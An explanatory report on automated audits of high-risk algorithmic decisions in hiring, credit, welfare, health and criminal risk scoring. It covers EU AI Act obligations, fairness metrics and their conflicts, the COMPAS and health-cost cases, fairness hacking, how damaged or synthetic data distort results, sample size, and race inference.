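# Automated audits of high-risk algorithmic decisions: what each method can show, and how it can mislead

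## High-risk decisions and what an automated audit can check

An automated audit uses software to test a decision system. This report covers systems that make or influence high-risk decisions, such as those about a person's job, credit, benefits, health care, liberty or something similarly important. Auditors look mainly for discrimination against a group and for errors.

Hiring, lending and welfare offer ordinary examples of high-risk algorithmic decisions. An employer with 2,000 applications for a handful of posts uses a program to rank the CVs, and recruiters read the top 200. A bank converts income, debts and payment history into a credit score and refuses loans to applicants who score below a cut-off. A benefits office can investigate only one claim in fifty and uses a model to select which one. A person may make the final decision in all three cases, but the recruiters never see the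 applicants ranked below 200th.

The best-known legal list of high-risk uses is in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Programs that rank job applicants fall under employment. Essential services include credit scoring and systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to grant, cut or reclaim them. A model that only selects claims to investigate fits that wording less clearly. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

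If a system on the list poses no significant risk of harm, its maker may treat it as outside the high-risk class. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps the condition that the maker must document this assessment and that national authorities can request it. So the company that an auditor would examine is the first to judge whether the high-risk duties apply to it.

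### The parts of an audit

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, published a discussion paper called *Auditing algorithms* in 2022. It uses "audit" for everything from reading a company's governance documents to testing an algorithm's outputs to inspecting its inner workings. Auditors mostly automate the testing, and a test has five parts: a question, data or test inputs, a calculation, a threshold and a report.

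An audit of the CV-ranking program needs a question narrow enough to answer, such as whether the program shortlists women at a lower rate than men. "Is the program fair?" is too broad, because people mean several incompatible things by "fair". The auditor also needs material for the test, which may be records of real applicants and their scores, or inputs written for the audit, such as pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. The test is a calculation on that material. Before seeing the results, the auditor should set a threshold for how large a difference counts as a problem. The auditor then reports what they tested, what they found and what follows from it.

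Software can do the calculation and much of the preparation without a person. It can run ten thousand CVs through the program overnight, work out the shortlisting rate for every group, repeat this each month and send an alert when a figure crosses the threshold. A person doing this by hand would be slower and make more mistakes.

Choosing the question takes human judgement, because it depends on which harms matter and which law applies. People also have to set the threshold, decide whether last year's applicants resemble this year's, and interpret any gap the software finds. A gap caused by the job's requirement for a nursing licence calls for a different response from one caused by the program marking down career breaks, but the two can look identical in the output. Some auditors now give parts of this judgement to language models, with mixed reliability.

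The DRCF regulators stress that an algorithm usually sits inside a wider "decision architecture", which may include human review before a final decision. An audit of the ranking program alone leaves out what recruiters do with the ranking, and they might correct its errors or add their own.

### The numbers in a result

A small invented example can introduce the statistics. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from each of two groups, and the program shortlists some of them. The employer later tests all 200 and so learns who was qualified.

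| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 36 | 26 |
| Qualified but rejected | 14 | 24 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 4 | 4 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 46 | 46 |
| **Total shortlisted, of 100** | **40** | **30** |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here 40% for group A and 30% for group B. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A common rule of thumb in the United States, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two rates, which is 10 percentage points in this example. The ratio and the gap describe the same difference but can give very different impressions. If the program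 had shortlisted 4% of group A and 3% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be 1 percentage point.

Neither figure reflects whether applicants were qualified, so an auditor also counts errors. A *false negative* is a qualified applicant whom the program rejected, and a *false positive* is an unqualified one whom it shortlisted. The program rejected 14 of the 50 qualified applicants in group A, a false negative rate of 28%, and 24 of 50 in group B, or 48%. The false positive rate was 4 in 50, or 8%, in both groups. Group B's lower shortlisting rate is therefore due entirely to the program rejecting more of its qualified applicants. In practice, an employer can seldom calculate these error rates, because it rarely learns how good its rejected applicants were.

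"Positive" refers to the outcome the system is designed to detect, which can be bad for the person concerned. In the benefits example, a positive is a claim that the model selects for investigation, and a false positive is an honest claim selected for investigation. Anyone reading an audit should check which outcome the auditor calls positive.

The gap could also be due to chance. The 200 applicants are a sample of all the people the program might screen, and another 200 would have produced somewhat different rates. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −3 to 23 points. (If an auditor drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.) *Statistical significance* depends on how often chance alone would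 produce a gap at least this large. If the program selected both groups at the same rate, a gap of 10 points or more in either direction would appear in about 14% of samples of this size. By convention, a result is significant when that figure is below 5%, so this one is not.

With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 6 and 14 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 samples. The phrase "no significant difference" can therefore mislead in an audit report. It is true of the small sample, but those data are also compatible with a gap of 23 points. A reader who took the phrase to mean equal treatment would have a false pass, an audit that reports no problem where there may well be one. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because with half a million applicants in each group, a gap of half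 a point would be highly significant but might be too small to matter.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study of the data that auditors need, cites earlier advice to report intervals for measures such as the impact ratio. The common practice has been to report single values, but an impact ratio of 0.75 is hard to interpret without an interval or a sample size.

### Who audits, and how much they can see

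An organisation can audit its own system (a first-party audit) or hire a firm to do it (a second-party audit). Researchers, journalists and campaign groups carry out third-party audits on their own initiative, without a contract. Regulators also audit, and they can often compel an organisation to cooperate.

An internal team has full access, but it reports to the people whose product it is testing. A hired firm is more independent, but the client pays it and usually sets the scope. The DRCF found in 2022 that outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could enter the audit market without proof of quality. It also concluded that an audit without agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". Outsiders are the most independent but generally have the least access. Organisations are reluctant to cooperate with them, and scraping websites for data exposes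 them to legal risk.

Regulators can get more access. Australia's competition authority inspected the ranking algorithm of the hotel site Trivago and found that it favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. But even where the law allows such audits, Zaccour and colleagues note that data protection authorities may lack the resources for them and typically choose other kinds of investigation.

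What an auditor can establish depends heavily on access. The table sets out the main levels, using the hiring program as the example.

| Access | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Totals for each group | Recompute the impact ratio, while trusting the totals |
| Documents | Design notes, internal test results | Check what the maker intended and tested |
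| Individual records | A row for each applicant, with or without the program's output | Check the totals, divide the groups further, compare error rates if outcomes are known |
| Black-box access | The ability to submit CVs and see scores | Change one detail in a CV and see whether the score moves |
| White-box access | The model itself, including its parameters | Trace how the model arrives at a score |

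Grey-box access means a partial view of the model's workings. Access to a model is separate from access to data about people, so the levels of access do not run simply from least to most. An auditor who has every parameter of the ranking program but no records of real applicants cannot work out what share of women it shortlisted last year. When an organisation does share records, the steps it takes beforehand to protect privacy can distort the audit's result.

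Limited access also makes findings easier to dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported that its error rates differed by race. The tool's maker and some academics rejected the conclusion. Zaccour and colleagues attribute disputes of this kind largely to low access. Low access explains only part of this dispute, because much of it was about which measure of fairness was right, and more data would not have settled that.

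### What the law requires as of December 2026

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Under Article 113 of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many web pages still give the original date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it in the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July. They cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law applies to these decisions in the meantime.

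From December 2027, an organisation's duties will depend on its role. A provider, which develops a system or substantially changes one, will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It will also have to check its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent and correct them. A deployer, which only uses the system, will have to monitor it and keep it under human oversight. *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026), a German trade-press article that explains this division to banks, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

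Outside auditors have a small role in this scheme. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by an independent body. Providers of hiring, credit or benefits systems assess their own products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install a scoring product in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and the duties would not apply as long as the design stayed the same. For systems meant for public authorities, such as benefits offices, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

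Since July 2026, Article 4a has allowed providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Deployers may do this but are not required to. The organisation must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to them, delete them afterwards and record why it needed them. It must also keep them from "other parties". Read literally, that excludes an independent auditor, and it is unclear whether a hired firm working on the organisation's own computers counts as another party. Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, advises banks to use the remaining year to test their scoring systems because, in its view, repairing a biased model takes months, IT Finanzmagazin reports.

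Harmonised standards are supposed to set out in detail how to comply. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

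The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, in any sector. The citation that gives it legal effect followed on 14 October in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Because the standard concerns how a provider organises its work, a provider can meet it and still sell a biased product.

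The standard most relevant to discrimination audits is still a draft. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* gives the standard's scope as the assessment and treatment of bias from data or from design choices in the algorithm. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft with the date November 2026. Until a final version is published and cited in the Official Journal, providers have no harmonised standard for measuring bias under the Act.

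In the United States, rules aimed specifically at these tools come mainly from states and cities. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, but it does not require an audit.

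## Choosing what the audit should measure

Software can compute dozens of fairness measures in a few seconds, but the auditor has to decide which one matters for the decision under audit. An auditor who picks the wrong measure can do every later step correctly and still pass a harmful system.

### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input.

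The researchers had the scores, later costs and medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. They checked the score's *calibration*, meaning whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcomes. Their costs were nearly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health.

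The developer had trained the software to predict medical spending, as most of the industry did. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and lower trust in the health system as likely reasons. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

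Two ordinary audits would have missed this. An auditor who checked calibration on cost would have passed the software, and one who compared selection rates would have got the direction of the bias wrong. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, which implies that the software selected White patients at 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. Under the four-fifths rule, that ratio suggests adverse impact against White patients, but the comparison ignores how much sicker the Black patients were.

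The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the software had passed over. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

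*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes that figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The original researchers tested that replacement separately and found a smaller change. Black patients made up 26.7% of the top group when they trained a model to predict chronic conditions, against 14.1% when they trained one in the same way to predict cost.

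Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which they do not name. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they then changed the prediction target to a mix of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were still working to add the change to a future version of the product.

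### COMPAS and the measures that cannot both hold

In the health study, illness was clearly a better target than cost. Sometimes, though, two reasonable measures conflict, and the auditor has to choose between them. The best-known case is the dispute over COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years, counting any score above 4 as "higher risk".

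| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, marked higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, marked low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, marked higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, marked low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
| **Share of "higher risk" who reoffended** | **63%** | **59%** |

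ProPublica based its case on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS marked Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The county used the scores in deciding whom to release before trial, so a false positive could keep someone in jail until trial.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. This matters to a judge, who sees the score without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend. If a score of 7 meant a different chance of reoffending for each race, the judge would have to take race into account to read it correctly. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) adds that meeting ProPublica's standard would have required systematically higher scores for White defendants, which many people would also call unfair.

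Both sides' numbers were roughly right. The measures conflict because the groups' *base rates* differ. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) prove that a tool cannot satisfy both kinds of measure when base rates differ, apart from special cases such as perfect prediction. The first paper also proves that a tool can come close on all the measures only when the data are close to one of those special cases.

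In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in A and 200 in B will reoffend. A tool flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

- In group A it flags 500 people, of whom 350 reoffend and 150 do not. The false positive rate is 150 ÷ 500 = 30%.
- In group B it flags 200 people, of whom 140 reoffend and 60 do not. The false positive rate is 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%.

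In general, if *p* is the base rate, *c* the share of reoffenders caught and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *c* and *v* are the same in both groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% while still catching 140 reoffenders would wrongly flag 240 people. Only 37% of the flagged people in group B would then reoffend, compared with 70% in group A. By the same arithmetic, if White defendants in Broward County had faced the error rates that Black defendants did, about 51% of the White defendants marked higher risk would have reoffended, compared with 63% of the Black defendants marked higher risk.

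There is a good argument for prioritizing false positives when a tool helps decide who stays in jail, because these errors can keep people in jail who would not have reoffended. But judges can also be misled if the same score corresponds to different reoffending rates in different groups. An auditor should at least report both measures alongside the base rates, and explain which one the verdict depends on and why.

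The base rates also need checking. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built a data set with too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the shares in the last row of the table but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

This correction does not address possible bias in the recorded outcome. ProPublica, following Northpointe's definition, counted a new arrest as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, arrests are a biased measure of crime, much as cost was a biased measure of illness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tool can satisfy either measure and still preserve such a bias.

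### Whether the score predicts anything

If an employer shortlisted applicants by lottery, selection rates and error rates would be about the same for every group. The lottery would pass most fairness tests, but the shortlist would be useless. An audit should therefore also test *validity*, which is whether the score predicts what it is supposed to predict.

A common statistic for risk scores is concordance, the share of pairs of people in which the one who reoffended, or reoffended sooner, had the higher score. Random scores would get about 50%. ProPublica found 63.6% for COMPAS using its low, medium and high categories. Northpointe's own study found 68%, and the company cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. The tool was about equally mediocre for White defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%). Still, people with high scores were 3.5 times as likely to reoffend as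 people with low scores.

In hiring, the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants makes validity harder to test. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, got round this by generating CVs for which they knew the right answer. They took 186 real job descriptions and, for each job, had a language model write a CV that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. They also made reworded versions with the same qualifications but different signals of race and gender. The test had two parts:

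- **Criterion validity:** when one candidate is better qualified, does the screener choose that candidate?
- **Discriminant validity:** when two candidates are equally qualified, does the screener decline to choose between them?

The researchers tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, using several versions of the prompt because wording can affect the answers. Across three sets of CVs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equally qualified candidates in 96% to 99% of pairs. It would have scored well in an audit that measured only equal treatment. But when one candidate was better, it chose that candidate in only 43% to 72% of pairs, and nearly all of its failures were refusals to choose. An auditor needs to measure both discriminant validity (whether the model declines to choose between equals) and criterion validity (whether it chooses the better candidate), because a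 screener that always refused would score 100% on the first and zero on the second.

The best model on criterion validity, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the better candidate in 92% to 97% of pairs. Most models did worse when the candidates differed by only one qualification, which is probably common among applicants for competitive jobs. The test is also easier than real hiring, because the better candidate has every qualification the other has and more. A screener may therefore pass and still misjudge real applicants, though failing would show a serious problem. The result of any validity test also depends on what it counts as the right answer, and the health software would have passed a test that used cost.

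### How the auditor's choices change the verdict

After settling on a target, an auditor still has to choose a metric, a threshold, a sample and a way of grouping people. If the audited organization controls these choices, it can try many combinations and publish the most flattering result. Meding and Hagendorff call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

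An auditee can easily hide a gap by merging groups. Suppose 100 people apply from each of three groups, and a program shortlists 50 from group A, 60 from group B and 30 from group C. Group C's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold. If the auditee merges B and C into one "minority" group, that group's selection rate is 45%, against 50% for A. The ratio is now 0.9, and the program passes. Pooling applicants for different jobs can hide a gap in a similar way.

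The choice of metric can reverse the direction of a finding. Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on an American survey to predict how much health care people would use, and computed 12 fairness metrics by race. Four indicated bias against White people and eight against Black people.

Their results also show how correcting for multiple tests, normally a sensible safeguard, can hide a problem. The model's true positive rate (the share of actual positives it found) differed by race by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The survey had 134 attributes that an auditor could test, and correcting for all of them widened the interval until it included zero. The correction is right if the auditor set out to test all 134. But an auditee worried about a finding on race could add irrelevant attributes until the finding stopped being significant.

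Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how much evaluation choices can change a model's score when the metric stays fixed. They built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts who has public health insurance in the United States, and scored each version in 28 ways, combining two methods of grouping races, the option to drop certain small groups, and seven choices of sample, such as only Los Angeles or only citizens. The metric ran from 0 (equal error rates) to 1 (completely unequal). For 94.5% of the versions, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One version with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

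That result probably overstates the freedom a careful auditor would have. It comes from one data set and includes options that few auditors would defend, such as dropping small racial groups. Some of the groups were also so small that their rates could easily be 0% or 100% by chance. But an auditee that wants a good score needs only one option that readers will accept.

The choice of threshold also affects the result. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be false positives, instead of about twice as likely. An auditor also cannot safely borrow a threshold from elsewhere. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) tests this by setting a threshold on 2,000 simulated fair cities that lack a harmless kind of geographic clustering, then applying it to simulated cities that may have that clustering.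 The threshold then reflects the wrong population, and better estimates from the audited city cannot correct that.

Missing data on race or sex can also change an audit's conclusion, even when no one intends to mislead. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) compared audits on incomplete demographic labels with audits on complete ones. The conclusion differed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. It differed in 20.1% when 80% of people had labels, and in 60.2% when no one did. Many of these reversals involved very small differences. The overall figure falls to 18.1% if we count only cases where both audits found a difference of at least one percentage point.

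### Fixing the plan, or reporting every combination

One remedy is *pre-registration*, in which the auditor records the whole plan before seeing any results. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) sets out such a protocol. The auditor chooses the fairness criterion, specifies the protected attribute, and sets a tolerance band for acceptable gaps. If the auditor has to infer the attribute, the plan also records the method and its expected accuracy. A system passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the band.

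This rule prevents a program from passing just because the sample is small. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the earlier example with 100 applicants per group would not pass, because its interval ran from −3 to 23 points.

A plan can also list what the audit leaves out. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models that its developers registered in October 2026, publishes its hypotheses and a list of what it will not test. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of checks on AI benchmarks, shows a reasonable way to handle changes to a plan. It discloses that it dropped one model and a planned human review, withdraws the claims that depended on the review, and labels analyses of problems discovered later as exploratory.

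Pre-registration has two weaknesses. First, an auditee can run the tests privately and then register a plan it knows will pass. Testing on data that do not exist yet, such as next quarter's applicants, makes this harder. Second, a plan can commit the audit to the wrong measure. The software would have passed an honest, pre-registered test of whether the health score predicted cost equally well for both races.

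Simson and colleagues propose a second remedy, called a *multiverse analysis*. The auditor lists every plausible choice, runs all the combinations and reports the full range of results. This takes little computation for a finished model, since their 28 evaluations needed no retraining. Readers can then see whether the verdict holds under most combinations or only a few.

Meding and Hagendorff are wary of reporting every metric, because metrics express different ideas of fairness and can contradict each other. They would have an auditor report only the metrics it can justify, and explain why some do not count if it does report them all. The two proposals are fairly easy to combine. An auditor can name one main measure in advance, justify it, and then vary the sample, grouping and threshold to see whether the result holds. The auditor should also choose which combinations to test, because an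 auditee could pad the list with ones that make the system look good.

### Simple group measures as a diagnosis

Simple group measures are still useful. Ragnedda and Ruiu, who want audits to ask who chose a system's objective and why, still say that error rates by group "remain important". A gap in selection or error rates shows an auditor where to look, even when it does not establish that the system is unfair. When a system fails a test under the *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* protocol, the auditor searches for the variables behind the gap and repeats the test within risk levels and regions to locate the problem.

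Researchers exposed the problem with the health software using a simple measure, the average number of chronic illnesses among patients of each race with the same score. The measure worked because it compared the score with illness, which the programme was meant to treat.

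## Getting data that can support a finding

Few auditors get records as complete as those in the health software study. Most work with whatever the audited organization agrees to release or a court order or public records request produces, and the form of the data limits what they can find.

### What each kind of data permits

If published totals separate correct decisions from incorrect ones, an auditor can use them to compute error rates as well as selection rates. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such totals to examine the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowance. Zaccour and colleagues note that the analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor cannot break published totals down any further.

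An auditor who has individual records with the model's outputs can choose which groups to compare and which metric to use. ProPublica had this kind of data for COMPAS. If the records come without outputs, the auditor needs to run them through the model. An auditor who cannot query the model can try to train a copy, if they know what type of model it is and how the auditee configured it. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, rebuilt the family allowance fund's fraud model in 2023 and tested the copy on made-up profiles of typical claimants.

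Auditees often alter records before sharing them. They may anonymise the records by removing or blurring details that could identify someone, or send synthetic records, which software generates to describe invented people who statistically resemble the real ones. An auditor can run the same calculations on altered records as on real ones, but may get different answers. Anonymising also tends to remove surnames and addresses, which auditors need if they have to infer race.

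### How damaged data change the result

Zaccour and colleagues measured these effects by simulating audits of two models they had built. One predicted whether people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people. The audit compared the shares of Black and White people whom the model labelled as future reoffenders. The other model predicted whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using 221,702 survey records. Its audit averaged the racial gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

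Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To see how an audit performs when the gap is large, the researchers also made versions in which they reassigned 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the other 30%, repeating this over 100 random splits. They used the intact audit data to get a baseline 95% interval for the gap. They then damaged the data in various ways and counted how often the new estimates fell inside that interval.

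| What the auditor receives | Reoffending, small gap | Reoffending, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the audit records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the audit records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without the weakest input variable | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records without the six weakest | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Records missing 1% of key values for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
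| Records missing 5% of those values | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records, best result in each case | 7% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |
| Totals with moderate noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Totals with heavy noise | 94% | 63% | 99% | 73% |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right verdict, because a large gap can be measured inaccurately and still look large. Small gaps are easier to misread. When the reoffending model had a true gap of 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. For one fixed model, sampling error alone would reverse a gap of that size in only about 1% of the larger samples and 5% of the smaller ones. The study's figures are probably higher partly because it repeatedly retrained the model and resampled the data.

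Missing variables matter when the auditor has to run the records through the model. In that case, they shrank large gaps towards zero, and losing the strongest predictors could hide a gap altogether. An auditor who does not know the model's full list of inputs cannot tell that this has happened. If the auditee instead supplies outputs that it computed on complete records, deleting columns afterwards does not change the gap.

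The researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group, because such groups often have less complete records. When the model treated the groups about equally, the deletions made the gap between them look bigger than it was, but when the gap was large, they made it look smaller.

Synthetic data did worst. The study tried four generators, and all of them understated the real gaps. Records from one generator, PrivBayes, showed equal treatment whether the real gap was small or large. An auditee could therefore supply synthetic records in good faith and still pass an audit it should fail. Newer generators may do better, but an auditor should ask for evidence that the generator reproduces known gaps between groups.

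The noisy totals in the table use *differential privacy*, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular person is in the data. A parameter called epsilon (ε) controls the amount of noise, and a lower value means more noise and more privacy. With this study's method, the average error in each count is 1/ε people, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 (the moderate noise in the table) and 20 people at ε = 0.05 (the heavy noise). An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 2,000, so moderately noisy totals from the full data did better than every kind of damaged record. But in a group of 30, the same error could change the selection rate by about 7 percentage points.

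Zaccour and colleagues recommend noisy totals for routine public release, but not as a substitute for individual records, which an auditor needs to work out why a gap exists.

Audits of copied models were about as reliable as audits with real outputs when the number of audited records was the same. But training the copy used 70% of the auditor's records, and the reoffending audit would have needed about 160% more data to compensate. Missing values also affected the copies more. The study assumed that the auditor knew the model's type and settings, which an uncooperative company is unlikely to reveal.

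These results come from simple comparisons of two groups, with one fault in the data at a time. Real audit data often have several faults, so results in practice may be worse than those in the table.

### How many people an audit needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that an audit detects a gap of a given size if the gap really exists. Auditors commonly aim for 80%. Suppose a program selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. With equal groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

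*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 388.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 comes from the desired power, and 0.45 is the average of the two rates. For 90% power, the auditor needs about 520 people per group. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. For example, detecting a difference between 50% and 45% with 80% power takes about 1,565 people per group.

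Now suppose group A has 1,000 members but group B has only 30, of whom the program selects 12. The measured gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 28. If the true gap is 10 points, an audit of this size has about a 19% chance of detecting it. Adding a million people to group A would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from group B. For the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the gap would have to be about 25 points, which would mean the program selects group B at half the rate of group A.

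The impact ratio is also unreliable with so few people. If the program selected both groups at a true rate of 50%, it would still pick 11 or fewer of the 30 about one time in ten, which would put the ratio below 0.8. An auditor can combine several hiring rounds if the program and the job stayed the same. Otherwise, the data cannot settle the question.

### When nobody recorded race

American credit card companies and car lenders have to show that they do not discriminate by race, but they generally cannot require applicants to state their race and may ask for it only to check compliance. Auditors therefore often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives.

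Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 White Americans and 5 in every 10,000 Black Americans. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 2 ÷ (0.6 + 2), or about 77%.

This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the counterexample of an Asian American called Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census data used in the calculation often undercount minorities and that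 the census surname files omit many of their less common names, so the method's errors are related to race.

McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. The race BISG rated most likely was correct for 76% of voters when it used their county and 80% when it used their census block. Those rates are only about 5 and 9 percentage points better than guessing "White" every time, since about 71% of the state's voters in the data were White.

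Errors in the inferred race can push the measured gap in either direction. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain this with an invented lender that serves two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 residents from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap is 70% − 30% = 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the most likely group for their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points.
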